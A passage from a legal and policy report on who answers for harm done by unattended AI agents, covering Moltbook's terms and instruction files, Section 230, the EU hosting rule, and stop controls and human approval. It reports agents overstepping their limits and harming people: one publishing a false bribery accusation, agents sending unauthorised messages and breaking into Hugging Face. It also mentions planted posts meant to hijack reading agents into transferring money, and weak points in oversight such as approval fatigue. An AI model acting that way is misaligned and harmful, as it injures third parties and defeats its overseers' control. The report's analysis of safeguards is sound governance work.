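A compensation fund can pay victims even if the owner never complied with any requirement. Many countries already use such funds, financed by motor insurers, to compensate people hit by drivers the police cannot trace. A fund for harm caused by agents could collect a levy from model providers, cloud hosts or registered owners.

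The levy would make careful owners pay for reckless ones, and it would give anonymous owners no new reason to be careful. Motor funds work partly because most drivers buy insurance, so hit-and-run claims are a small addition to a large pool. No such pool exists for agents yet. A levy on model providers would also not reach owners who run a model at home. The fund would also need safeguards against people who use their own agent to harm their own business and then claim as victims.

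### Liability for those who enabled it or profited

Of the proposals, residual liability is the most likely to reach someone with enough money to pay. Profits can be traced even when there is no record of ownership, especially if agents share their surplus with their developers, as Qu and colleagues expect. Anyone who could link the developer's wallet to a person would have a defendant who had chosen to benefit from the agent.

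The word "enabled" is hard to limit. It could cover the developer, the model provider, the cloud host, the volunteers who wrote the framework and the buyers of the agent's tokens. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a commentary on the Lido ruling, warns that a token buyer who became a general partner could face almost unlimited exposure to an organisation's existing liabilities. If contributors to free software faced the same risk, many would stop contributing.

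Chhabria's distinction between participating and merely buying is a sensible way to limit who is liable. A developer who launched the agent without a stop command and takes a weekly share of its earnings has done much more than a volunteer who fixed a bug in OpenClaw. A court could hold the developer liable for the full loss and the volunteer for nothing. The host's liability is less clear, because it profits from the agent but may know nothing about it until a victim complains. The host would have a much weaker defence if it kept renting the agent a server after the complaint.

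Benedict warns that pseudonymous owners and layers of software may leave no person or legal entity to penalise. He wants any autonomous organisation that holds assets or makes trades to keep records that the public can audit. Ooki is a partial counterexample, since the court found an entity to penalise without naming its members. But Ooki had a treasury, a website and founders who had been active in the United States, and an anonymous agent may have none of these.

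No single remedy would cover the $500,000 loss. A $10,000 bond and the agent's wallet would together yield $124,072. The remaining $375,928 would have to come from anyone who profited or, if they can't be found, from a fund. It makes sense to turn to the fund last, so that people who paid into it and whose agents were careful don't cover a loss that someone else could.

### Ten agents and one server

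Sometimes there are too many owners to single one out. Suppose ten agents with ten different owners each send 100 requests to a small company's server at the same moment. The server fails when it receives 600 requests, and the company loses $100,000.

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. If any one of the ten agents had sent nothing, the server would still have received 900 requests and failed, so each owner can truthfully say that their agent made no difference. A court that applied only this test would find that none of the owners caused the crash, even though their agents together did.

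The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, addresses this problem by allowing an act to count as a cause if it belonged to a group of acts that was enough to produce the harm. Any six of the ten agents were enough, so each agent belongs to such a group and its requests can count as a cause. But the company must also show that each owner was at fault, and sending 100 requests may be reasonable. An owner could therefore escape liability if they had no reason to expect the other nine agents.

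If all ten owners were careless and equally responsible, and the company can identify four of them, how much it can recover depends on whether each owner owes only a share of the loss or all of it.

| | Proportional liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four pays | $10,000 | $25,000, if they split the loss equally |
| Company recovers | $40,000 (40%) | $100,000 (100%) |
| Company's remaining loss | $60,000 | None |
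| Recovery if only one of the four can pay | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Under proportional liability, the victim bears the shares of the six owners who can't be found. Joint liability moves those shares to the four who can, so each pays two and a half times their own share. They have a right to recover the excess from the other six, but they can't use it unless those owners are identified. In the last row, one owner pays $100,000 under joint liability despite being responsible for only a tenth of the requests.

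Lido's investors faced joint liability because they were allegedly partners in one business. These ten owners have never met, so a court would need another reason to impose joint liability, and many American states have restricted it among independent wrongdoers. Joint liability would also give owners a reason to stay anonymous, since those who registered their agents would pay for those who didn't. A compensation fund could work better here than for a single ownerless agent. If the four identified owners each paid $10,000 and the fund paid the remaining $60,000, the company would recover its full loss and each owner would pay only their own share.

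The answer also changes if several agents share an owner. If one person owned five of the ten, the server would have received only 500 requests without them and survived, so that owner clearly caused the failure under the ordinary test. An owner of four did not, because the other six agents sent 600 requests, which was enough to cause the failure. A person with five agents therefore has a strong reason to pose as five people, as some owners on Moltbook may have done.

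A single party may also have caused all ten agents to act at once. If a platform's recurring instructions directed them to send requests to the same address at the same time, removing that line from the instructions would have kept the server running, whereas removing one owner would not.

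## Can a platform operator disclaim responsibility for what agents do on its platform?

If a platform's instructions set off the ten agents that crashed the server, the server's owner would want to sue the platform operator. The operator would probably answer that its terms of service make each agent's owner responsible for what that agent does. If the complaint were about an agent's post, the operator could also claim hosting immunity, which protects a service from liability for content that others supply. Moltbook is a good test of both defenses because it rewrote its terms in March 2026 and researchers have recovered old versions of its instructions to agents.

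### Moltbook's terms before and after Meta bought it

Moltbook opened in January with five short rules. Financial Express' *How Meta's new terms of service for Moltbook* describes them as leaning towards holding the agents themselves liable. According to Shapiro's *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (2026), agents were responsible for the content they posted, and owners had to monitor and manage their agents. Shapiro's account is a weaker source because she wrote it with help from ChatGPT and drew on an earlier news report.

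Making the agent responsible did not help anyone it harmed, because an agent is not a legal person. The owner's duty to monitor the agent was more useful, because an owner who never looked at its posts had broken a rule. But the owner owed that duty to Moltbook, and the rules gave the site no responsibility.

Days after Meta bought Moltbook in March, the platform replaced its five rules with a long legal document. A clause in bold capitals denies agents any "legal eligibility" to use the service and makes users "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do. Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios de las acciones* reports that this applies regardless of how closely users supervise their agents or what the users intended or knew. Moltbook may also suspend users who break its policies, and owes them nothing if it does. According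 to Digital Today, which cites a Business Insider report of 16 March, users must be at least 13, and Moltbook doesn't guarantee that what agents write is reliable.

The new clause rules out the most likely excuse from an owner of an unattended agent, that they weren't watching. Read literally, it also covers acts that Moltbook's own instructions prompted.

### Machine accounts on GitHub

GitHub's terms, effective 27 April 2026, require a human, not a bot, to create every account. A person can set up a "machine account" solely for automated tasks by accepting the terms on its behalf and supplying a valid email address. Several people may direct the machine, but the account's owner remains "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Each person may have only one free machine account in addition to a free personal one.

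GitHub and Moltbook hold owners about equally responsible for their agents. The main difference is that GitHub requires a human to accept responsibility before the agent does anything, whereas an agent can register on Moltbook by itself and wait for a human to confirm the account. Unlike Moltbook, GitHub also doesn't send machine accounts a list of things to do.

GitHub's rule doesn't reveal who the responsible human is, though. A real name is optional unless the account is paid or belongs to a company. MJ Rathbun's owner could have followed the rule and still been anonymous to Shambaugh, who would have known only that somebody with an email address had accepted responsibility.

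X has adopted a similar clause. According to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), from 9 October users are responsible for their use of the service, including "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". This clause goes further than Moltbook's in one respect, because Moltbook's users bring their own agents, while a feature of X may be software that X wrote and runs.

### Whom the terms bind

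Like a model provider's terms, a platform's terms bind only the people who accepted them, so they could not stop the engineer from suing Moltbook over an agent's accusation. At most, they might help Moltbook recover its losses from the agent's owner.

Moltbook might also struggle to show that an owner had accepted its terms. An agent has no legal standing to use the site under those terms, so it presumably can't accept them for itself. People had verified only a small fraction of the agents registered there. For the rest, Moltbook would have to show that someone sent the agent to the site and had reason to know about the terms. That would be easier against an owner who told the agent to join than against someone like Jack Luo, whose agent joined a dating site without being asked.

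Courts also limit how far a company can disclaim responsibility for its own conduct. European consumer law lets courts disregard unfair standard terms, and many American courts won't enforce a waiver that covers gross negligence or deliberate wrongs. An agent's owner could argue that it is unfair to make them pay for something the agent did on Moltbook's instructions. That argument depends on how much those instructions control what agents do.

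### Six changes to Moltbook's instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues tried to measure this control. Moltbook published three instruction files for agents: one described what they could do on the site, one contained the recurring checklist, and one, added later, set limits on their behaviour. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, held 41 copies of these files from 30 January to 5 March. The team compared each copy with the next and found six changes within the period covered by its data on agents' posts.

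For each change, the team compared agents' behaviour in the seven days before with the seven days after (four days for the last change). The researchers call these natural experiments because Moltbook made the changes for its own reasons and they only observed what followed.

| Date (2026) | Change in the instructions | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
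| 5 February | Visit the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps for an agent's first 24 hours: 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | First-day actions fell 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96 per new agent |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community, m/general | Crypto posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
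| 25 February | A maths puzzle for each new post, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts rose 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | A shorter checklist that put replies first and discouraged posting merely because time had passed | Posts fell 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints change agents' behaviour immediately, while agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist. The detailed figures support a weaker conclusion, but if the stronger one is right, whoever edited the files decided how more than 100,000 agents behaved, and that behaviour did not emerge by itself.

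The 88% fall is much larger than the caps required. Subtracting posts from all first-day actions leaves about 29 other actions per new agent before the caps, presumably almost all comments, and about 0.4 afterwards, although the caps allowed 20 comments. Commenting had fallen across the whole site, from 2.2 million comments on one day in early February to fewer than 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February, and the caps didn't apply to older agents. New agents' posts hardly changed, averaging 3.78 before the caps and 3.57 after, so some agents exceeded the limit of three posts.

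Most of the 83% fall in crypto posts reflected a general fall in posting. The team's figures imply that m/general received about 59,400 posts a day before the rule and 11,700 after it. Posts there on other subjects, which the rule did not discourage, fell by about 79%. The week before the rule also included the busiest days for posting in the whole study. Crypto's share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. That share was down to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, so the rule may have worked slowly, but the team describes its effect as swift.

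The 48% fall in March started from an unusually high level. Posting had more than doubled after 25 February, and even after the fall, 17,616 posts a day was 45% more than in the week before the surge. The team attributes the fall directly to the new line about not posting just because time had passed, but it can't date the new checklist exactly because the archive first captured it on 5 March.

### What backfired and what stayed the same

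On 25 February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle as a check on new posts. This seems to have had the opposite of its intended effect, as spam nearly doubled as a share of posts and crypto's share of m/general rose from 15.1% to 53.1%. But Moltbook loosened the rules on following at the same time, so nobody can tell which change, if either, caused the increases.

Much of the surge may also have stayed hidden. A post was supposed to be invisible until its author solved the puzzle, and the share of verified posts fell from 60.3% to 27.6%. That works out to a 19% rise in verified posts, from about 7,300 a day before the change to about 8,700 after it.

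More frequent visits also made the number of posts grow so quickly after 5 February that most received no comment. The median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds, although the team describes the agents as responding faster.

Through all six changes, agents kept an agreeable tone, used much the same vocabulary in every community, and mostly wrote profiles about AI and technology. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this consistency to the language models, though they judged vocabulary by impression rather than measuring it. Agents also continued to neglect threads they had started. They took part in 13.1% of these threads before the March checklist made replies the top priority and in 12.7% afterwards, but four days is a short time to see a change. The team blames the old checklist for the neglect in one passage and the models in another.

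### How much the experiments can prove

All the agents had access to the same files, so the team had no comparison group that kept the old instructions. The seven-day periods also overlap; for example, the week after the new caps covers almost the same days as the week before the crypto rule. The early comparisons include days when the site was offline. The number of new agents per week rose from 24,478 to 68,629, and the newcomers may have been a different kind of agent.

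It is also hard to tell hard constraints from soft guidance. The crypto rule was a sentence in a text file, just like the advice on upvoting that agents had ignored. The numerical limits may have been no more binding. Five days after the limit of 100 comments a day appeared, the four accounts that Li studied wrote about 33,000 comments each, nearly all in one day, so Moltbook's servers evidently did not enforce the limit against them.

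Moltbook's server logs could settle much of this. They would show which agents had fetched a new version of the file and when, and researchers could compare those agents with ones that had stopped fetching it. Meta now controls any logs that survive.

On the present evidence, Moltbook's files gave many agents a routine, and changes to the files probably affected how often those agents posted. The experiments can't show where the claims in any particular post came from, and a host's liability under American law depends mainly on that.

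### Section 230 and the Roommates.com test

Hosting immunity in the United States comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Its main clause bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines that provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Congress was partly reacting to a 1995 ruling that exposed the online service Prodigy to liability for a user's post because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Operators can now delete some posts without becoming liable for the ones they leave up.

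The protection is very broad. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user advertised T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received many abusive calls and complained repeatedly to America Online. A federal appeals court held that the company was immune even though it knew about the posts and nobody had identified their author. Under that ruling, GitHub could have ignored every complaint about MJ Rathbun's comments without becoming liable for their content.

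An operator loses its immunity for content that it helped to make unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a website that matched people with rooms to rent. The site made users choose from menus to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to decide which listings they saw. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the operator had contributed materially to what made the content allegedly unlawful. It denied immunity for the required questions and filtered searches because the site had demanded information that housing law might forbid it to request. It upheld immunity for the open comments box, where users wrote whatever they liked. The company eventually won in 2012, when the court decided that the housing law didn't cover the choice of a roommate.

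Moltbook's checklist resembles the comments box. It directed agents to look at the feed and perhaps to comment or post, and those instructions don't contribute to what makes a false accusation of bribery unlawful. If the engineer sued over such a post, Moltbook would probably be immune. The answer would change if the checklist directed agents to name a person who had rejected their code and explain what was wrong with that person's character. Moltbook's actual rule against crypto promotion would help its defence, since asking agents to avoid a kind of harmful post does not contribute to such posts.

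But Moltbook wrote the instruction files itself, so no other provider supplied them. A claim about the files would also avoid Section 230 if it didn't depend on treating Moltbook as the publisher of someone else's words. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), three young men had died in a car crash after one of them used a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast he was travelling. The Ninth Circuit let the parents sue because their claim was about the product's design, not anything a user had published. The owner of the crashed server could similarly claim that a platform had negligently sent agents to it. Section 230 should not bar that claim, though the owner would still have to prove carelessness and causation.

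A federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a ten-year-old girl died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 did not protect, though other courts still protect recommendations. An instruction file is more plainly the operator's own expression than a ranked feed is, so Moltbook would risk losing Section 230 protection for its file even in courts that reject *Anderson*.

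### Can an agent be the "other" provider?

Section 230 protects an operator only if another person or entity provided the information. An agent isn't a legal person, and it is unclear whether an agent counts as an entity because the statute doesn't define the term. Moltbook's January rules closely matched the statute's wording by making agents responsible for their own posts, but a website's rules can't give a program legal status.

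Most cases won't require an answer, because the owner can be the other provider. An owner who picks the model, writes the agent's personality file and sends it to a site is at least partly responsible for what the agent posts. The model provider might be too. An owner's anonymity doesn't weaken the operator's defence, because the statute doesn't require anyone to know who the provider is, as *Zeran* shows. The March terms fit this argument better than the January rules did, since they name a human as the responsible party, but a court would still look at who created the post, regardless of the terms.

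This leaves people in Shambaugh's position badly off, because the law lets the platform blame an owner they can't find.

A platform operator's claim to immunity could be weaker when an agent has no owner. If the owner died last month, their choices still shape what the agent posts, and the operator could say that the owner was responsible when the agent began. But if an agent has rewritten its own files for years, runs on an openly available model and posts because a platform's checklist prompts it to, a victim could argue that only the platform operator is responsible for the post, so there is no "other" provider and no immunity. No reported decision appears to address this. A court would more likely attribute the post to the person who launched the agent, because otherwise operators would be liable for posts whose content they had no part in. If courts did read the "other" provider requirement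 literally, operators would at least have a strong reason to turn away agents without a verified owner.

An operator that also supplies the agent has a weaker case for disclaiming responsibility. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect content that an AI system generates itself. If one of X's autonomous features generated the accusation against the engineer, X would have to argue that the user was responsible for the output of X's own software. The new clause in X's terms might help it recover money from the user, but X's software would still have written the accusation.

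### The hosting rule in the EU

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives operators less protection. Under Article 6, a hosting service isn't liable for information it stores at a user's request if it doesn't know the information is illegal. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the information or block access to it to keep the exemption. For damages claims, it can also lose the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. The DSA doesn't create the liability itself, so a claimant still needs a case under national law.

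If Rathbun had attacked an engineer in Germany, a complaint to GitHub could therefore have changed GitHub's legal position. The complaint would have to let a careful operator recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. GitHub can't tell from the words alone whether an accusation of bribery is true, so the engineer would do better to attach evidence. The DSA also bars governments from requiring operators to monitor everything they store, so GitHub would not have had to find the post before she complained.

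The exemption covers information that a "recipient of the service" provides, and the DSA defines a recipient as a natural or legal person. An agent is neither, so the recipient must be its owner. That definition is narrower than the American wording, which leaves room to argue about what counts as an "entity". If an agent posts after its owner has died, the operator might be unable to name a recipient who provided the post, though a court might still treat the information as the former owner's. The question is theoretical so far.

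Under Article 6, an operator also isn't exempt if the recipient acts under the operator's "authority or control". This exception could matter a great deal for Moltbook, because agents there fetch and follow the platform's instructions. But the recipient is the agent's owner, who doesn't work for Moltbook and can delete the line that makes the agent fetch those instructions, so on a literal reading the exception doesn't apply. A court could take a broader view and ask who controlled the act that led to the complaint, especially if the owner had done nothing since joining.

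The EU's Court of Justice also denies the exemption to operators whose active role gives them knowledge of the content or control over it. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), it held that eBay could lose the exemption by helping sellers improve or promote their offers. In a 2021 case about YouTube, it held that automatic indexing and recommendations did not amount to knowledge of particular illegal videos. Moltbook plays a more active role than indexing when it uses a checklist to set when agents visit and which tasks they do first. But the checklist does not give Moltbook knowledge of any particular post, so Moltbook could defend itself more easily against a claim about one post than against a claim about a pattern the checklist encouraged.

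The hosting rule may not protect an operator from claims about personal data. In December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, which runs a Romanian marketplace for advertisements. An unknown user had posted a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had copied it. The court held that the company had its own duties under data protection law, including a duty to check advertisements for sensitive personal data before publishing them, and that the hosting rule did not exempt it from those duties. An agent network that let agents publish their owners' medical details could face the same argument. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no filter that stopped agents from posting personal data on Moltbook, and counted 1,237 different email addresses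 in its posts and comments.

### The case for the operator

An operator's most practical defence is that its platform carries too much content for people to review. Moltbook's agents produced about 200,000 posts and comments a day during the 40-day study. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 557 hours a day, or 70 moderators working eight-hour shifts, which a small start-up could hardly have afforded.

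Moltbook can also say that it was neutral. It published the same checklist for every agent, named no targets and asked for no particular opinion. The owners chose the models and wrote the prompts. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* cites a CNBC report that overstates the owners' role by saying that each post seemed to result from explicit human direction. Still, even agents that post on a timer run on a model and personality file that their owner chose. The habits that persisted through all six changes suggest that much of what the agents write comes from the models.

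In other ways Moltbook resembled ordinary social networks. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* lists the familiar problems of spam, coordinated manipulation by cryptocurrency promoters, and doubts about who was behind an account. If the law protects Reddit when its users cause these problems, Moltbook's operator can argue that it should get the same protection even though its users are programs.

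Holding operators liable for writing instructions would also give them an incentive to write none, and agents would then have no limits on posting or rule against financial spam. Congress worried about the same effect in 1996, after the Prodigy ruling seemed to punish a service for trying to moderate.

### The reply to the operator

Moltbook could schedule its members' visits, which an ordinary social network can't do. MacCleery (2026), in *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, complains that agents fetch and carry out new instructions without notifying their users. She attributes this to OpenClaw, but the line that made agents fetch Moltbook's file came from Moltbook. An owner who isn't told about a new instruction can't object to it, yet the March terms make that owner solely responsible for what follows.

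The appeal to scale is less convincing when a few accounts cause much of the trouble. Zerhoudi and colleagues ran a classifier on about 2.5 million posts and comments, and it marked 688,418 as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten accounts wrote 20.5% of those. The most prolific produced 22,447, many of them near copies that even a simple filter could catch. The classifier will have made mistakes, and some of these posts were merely unpleasant, but Moltbook could have reviewed ten accounts without 70 moderators.

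Connecting agents also creates a danger that ordinary social networks mostly lack, because a post can contain instructions that take over the agents that read it. MacCleery reports that security researchers found 500 posts with such attacks, some meant to make agents transfer money, and that one skill designed to steal from users reached the site's front page. Platformer argues that no mainstream social network had created such a way to spread malware to its users' devices. An operator that tells agents to read the feed every 30 minutes repeatedly exposes them to this risk.

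Moltbook's founders and Meta also stood to benefit. Meta said the purchase would open up new ways for agents to work for people and businesses, according to Financial Express. Profit alone doesn't remove hosting immunity in either legal system, since nearly every protected platform makes money from its users' content. But it does affect who should take precautions. Meta can enforce a comment limit more easily than thousands of hobbyists can watch their agents all day.

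A rule could also address the incentive argument by holding operators liable for harm that they request or make much more likely through their instructions, without penalising them for setting limits. Moltbook would then not risk liability by telling agents to avoid crypto promotion, but it would have good reason to think before telling all of them to visit the same address.

### Moltbook, GitHub and Ethereum

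An operator that instructs agents, as Moltbook does, shouldn't be able to disclaim responsibility for those instructions. Its terms can fairly make owners responsible for the model and prompts they chose, but not for a line that the operator added overnight and they never saw. American law already points roughly this way, because Section 230 covers the agents' posts but not the operator's own files. EU law could reach a similar result by treating these instructions as an active role, though no court has done so. In either system, a victim would have to show that the instruction helped cause the harm. Before-and-after averages for a whole site would be poor evidence of that, so the case would depend on the agent's transcript and the operator's logs.

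An operator that only hosts agents has a much better claim to disclaim responsibility for what they do. GitHub gave MJ Rathbun an account but did not direct it. GitHub's terms put responsibility on the person who set the agent running, who could have prevented the attack most easily. But GitHub lets this person remain unknown, so the terms may not help someone outside the contract. The EU's approach is more reasonable here than the American one, because the host need do nothing until someone complains and is then expected to deal with the complaint.

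The same company can both host other people's agents and supply its own. GitHub's terms also cover its own AI tools, including the coding assistant Copilot, and X hosts other people's agents and offers autonomous features of its own. A court would have to ask what the company did in relation to the particular act. GitHub is a host when someone else's agent posts a comment, but it is closer to the agent's supplier when its own tool posts one.

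A network that nobody runs, such as Ethereum, has no operator to write terms or disclaim responsibility. The people who own its thousands of computers might each claim immunity under Section 230, since somebody else supplied the information they store. The EU rule fits them badly because an owner who learns that the ledger contains an illegal message can delete it from one computer, but the other copies remain.

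Victims are therefore likely to turn to companies that offer a way into the network. A website that displays agents' entries from the ERC-8004 registry can hide an entry but can't erase it from the blockchain. In that respect it is an ordinary host, with the same protection as GitHub and, in the EU, the same duty to act on a good complaint. An agent that sends its transactions straight to the network doesn't need such a website, and no company's terms apply to what it does there.

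## Who can monitor or stop an unattended agent, and what do the rules require of them?

An agent that sends its transactions directly to Ethereum doesn't go through a platform operator, but it still needs a computer and a model, and the people who supply them may be able to stop it. *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists three safeguards that computer scientists were exploring: human approval for certain actions, automatic monitoring, and a way to shut an agent down. An owner can provide all three, but if the owner is absent, the safeguards depend on companies and volunteers who each see only part of what the agent does.

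### Seven parties that could intervene

The table's figures for OpenClaw's maintainer and for ClawHub come from *Case Study* (2026), a guide to using OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). ClawHub is the public site where OpenClaw users share skills.

| Party | What it can see | What it can switch off | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Transcripts, memory files, alerts | The gateway, the agent's accounts and keys | MJ Rathbun's owner responded to criticism of the attack on Shambaugh with one line of advice and left the agent running |
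| Model provider | The text of each call, including any emails and files in it | A customer's access to its models | An OpenAI team noticed its agents' unauthorised messages in late May 2026, weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Framework maintainer | Its own code and the flaws people report | Nothing already installed, though it can publish fixes and safer defaults | OpenClaw had released over 100 updates by 27 April 2026 |
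| Skill registry | The skills people upload | A skill's listing | Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub by 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February |
| Cloud host | The customer's account, payments and use of the machine | The machine | A 2023 court order against Ooki DAO also covered companies that hosted its website |
| Platform operator | Posts, logins and network addresses | Accounts and new sign-ups | RubyGems closed sign-ups for four days in May 2026 |
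| Payment service | Who pays whom, and how much | Payments, and sometimes a balance | In August 2022 Circle froze its USDC stablecoins at Tornado Cash addresses |

The cases for the host and the payment service are weak evidence because neither involved an AI agent, and in both a court or a government had already decided what to block. OpenAI owned the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so that case doesn't show how closely a model provider watches its customers' agents.

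A model provider can close a customer's account quickly, but it can't cut off a model whose weights are public, because anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy. An owner who loses access to one provider can also switch to another by entering a new API key. If the owner has died, an ordinary agent without money or a spare key would stop. Suspension may therefore work best against simple agents that nobody is looking after, provided someone reports them to the provider.

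The maintainer's fixes work only if somebody installs them, so an agent whose owner has gone may keep running with publicly known flaws. By late April 2026, according to IMDA, the tracking service OpenCVE had listed over 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw. More than ten were rated critical, meaning they could let a stranger take full control remotely without logging in. A criminal who used one to take over an abandoned agent would then be directing it.

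A registry can remove a malicious skill from its site, but not from the machines where it is already installed. Some malicious skills on ClawHub were disguised as video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers and carried a program that steals data from Apple computers.

A cloud host can stop an agent regardless of what the agent's program allows, but has little basis for deciding when. Customers expect the host not to read their files, and sealed hardware can prevent the host from doing so, so it will usually need a complaint that identifies the right machine. If the agent runs on a computer in the owner's home, there is no host to complain to. Platforms and payment services can cut an agent off from their own services, but it may carry on elsewhere.

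Shutting an agent down may also solve the problem only until someone restarts it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* recommends that after a break-in, owners rebuild the agent from a known clean version and include its persistent memory in the recovery. Otherwise, the agent could read an attacker's instructions in its notes and follow them again.

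### A stop control that the agent can't reach

The owner has the widest powers of the seven, but a badly configured agent can undo them. By default, OpenClaw runs with the privileges of the user account that installed it, so it may be able to change the settings meant to restrain it. IMDA recommends placing the kill switch, the logging and the limits on outgoing connections in a separate system that the agent can't access or change.

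One part of this design is a proxy, a program through which all the agent's outgoing requests must pass. The agent holds only placeholders for its passwords and keys. When it tries to post on a website, the proxy checks whether the owner has allowed that site, fetches the real credential from a secure store, adds it to the request and sends it on. The owner can stop the agent by shutting down the proxy. The model may keep producing requests, but they can't leave the machine and contain no working credentials.

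The proxy can also keep a record of the agent's outside activity that the agent can't edit. By default, OpenClaw saves its own log in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so IMDA advises owners to store the log elsewhere. A company with security staff could set all this up, but many hobbyists chose OpenClaw because it needs little setup.

### When approval becomes a formality

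Approval also needs the owner's attention. An agent that asks one question at each half-hourly heartbeat sends 48 requests a day, 16 of them while its owner sleeps for eight hours. The agent can wait until morning, which removes much of the point of running it at night, or go ahead without an answer. An owner with three such agents would wake to 48 requests. Reading them at two minutes each would take an hour and 36 minutes, and it would be tempting to approve them all at once.

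IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It warns that their approval can become unreliable because of alert fatigue, where people receive so many warnings that they stop reading them carefully, and automation bias, where they trust a system too much, especially one that has worked well in the past. Both get worse as an agent improves, because a reviewer who has approved 500 harmless requests has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

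IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds is probably not reading, but a low rejection rate can also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. An organisation could tell which is happening by inserting a few requests that any careful reviewer ought to reject, though a hobbyist has nobody to run that test.

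Asking for approval less often is more practical. The automation company Dayos, one of the framework's examples, sorted its internal IT requests by how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer has to approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Every two weeks, a reviewer checks a sample of the automatic work.

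Such checks find a mistake after it has happened, which is acceptable for a password reset that someone can reverse. A blog post accusing an engineer of taking bribes is harder to retract once people have copied it. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions for which it recommends human approval. By that standard, the consultant's agent should have waited for his approval before publishing, even if it could research and draft all night.

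Approvals can also last longer than the person giving them realises. In Tencent's coding tool CodeBuddy, approval of a file change lasts for one session, but approval to run a command on the computer is permanent for that project or command. The tool can ask again if a later command looks suspicious, but an old approval may still authorise a command months later that nobody has reviewed.

The framework recommends that software refuse an action by default when its human supervisors cannot be reached. That rule would not have helped with the agent MJ Rathbun, whose owner could be reached but usually declined to review its replies.

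### AgentBound and the willing owner

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a system called AgentBound for agents that run on a schedule while nobody is present. It sits between the agent and outside services and checks each proposed action against three sets of rules. The delegation determines what the agent may access. A "constitution" signed by the owner sets out when an action is acceptable. An action contract for the website describes what the action would do there, including whether it is reversible.

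Each check produces a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest one prevails:

D = max(d₁, d₂, d₃), where permit < review < deny

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the three verdicts and D is the result. In an example from the paper, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its delegation permits this, but version 3 of its constitution requires review, so the agent must wait for a person to approve the launch.

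For an agent that wakes repeatedly, the owner signs a standing delegation that identifies the agent and sets the maximum it may do, how often it runs and when the permission expires. The standing delegation can't authorise an action directly. At the start of each cycle, AgentBound uses it to create a short-lived task delegation that covers only that cycle's work and contains a hash of the current constitution. If the owner tightens the constitution's rules, the agent's next cycle uses the new version without a fresh login.

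AgentBound then produces a receipt that records the proposed action, the versions of the rules, the separate verdicts and the outcome. The agent signs the receipt and AgentBound's service countersigns it, so altering it later would invalidate the signatures. An auditor who has the receipt and those versions of the rules can rerun the decision and check that the result is the same. The receipt shows which rule allowed the agent to publish a post, for example, while an ordinary log might show only that the agent published it.

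If the consultant had used AgentBound with a rule requiring review of any post that accuses a named person, it would have held the bribery story until he reviewed it, provided the software recognised the draft as an accusation. If he had then approved the post, the receipt would have given the engineer good evidence that the consultant made the decision. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how well people write the rules. They don't claim that AgentBound stops attacks that manipulate the model, although it would still check any resulting action. They have designed a benchmark to measure how many violations get through but have not yet reported results.

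AgentBound can limit an agent only if the owner chooses to install it and the agent cannot reach outside services without passing through it. Careless or malicious owners have a reason to avoid it, since its receipts could become evidence against them. If an owner who installed it later dies, the agent is still limited because requests for review go unanswered and the standing delegation eventually expires.

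### The EU AI Act

The law could impose duties on owners who wouldn't take them on voluntarily. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, but the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Both must be a person, a company or another body, so an agent can't be a provider or a deployer.

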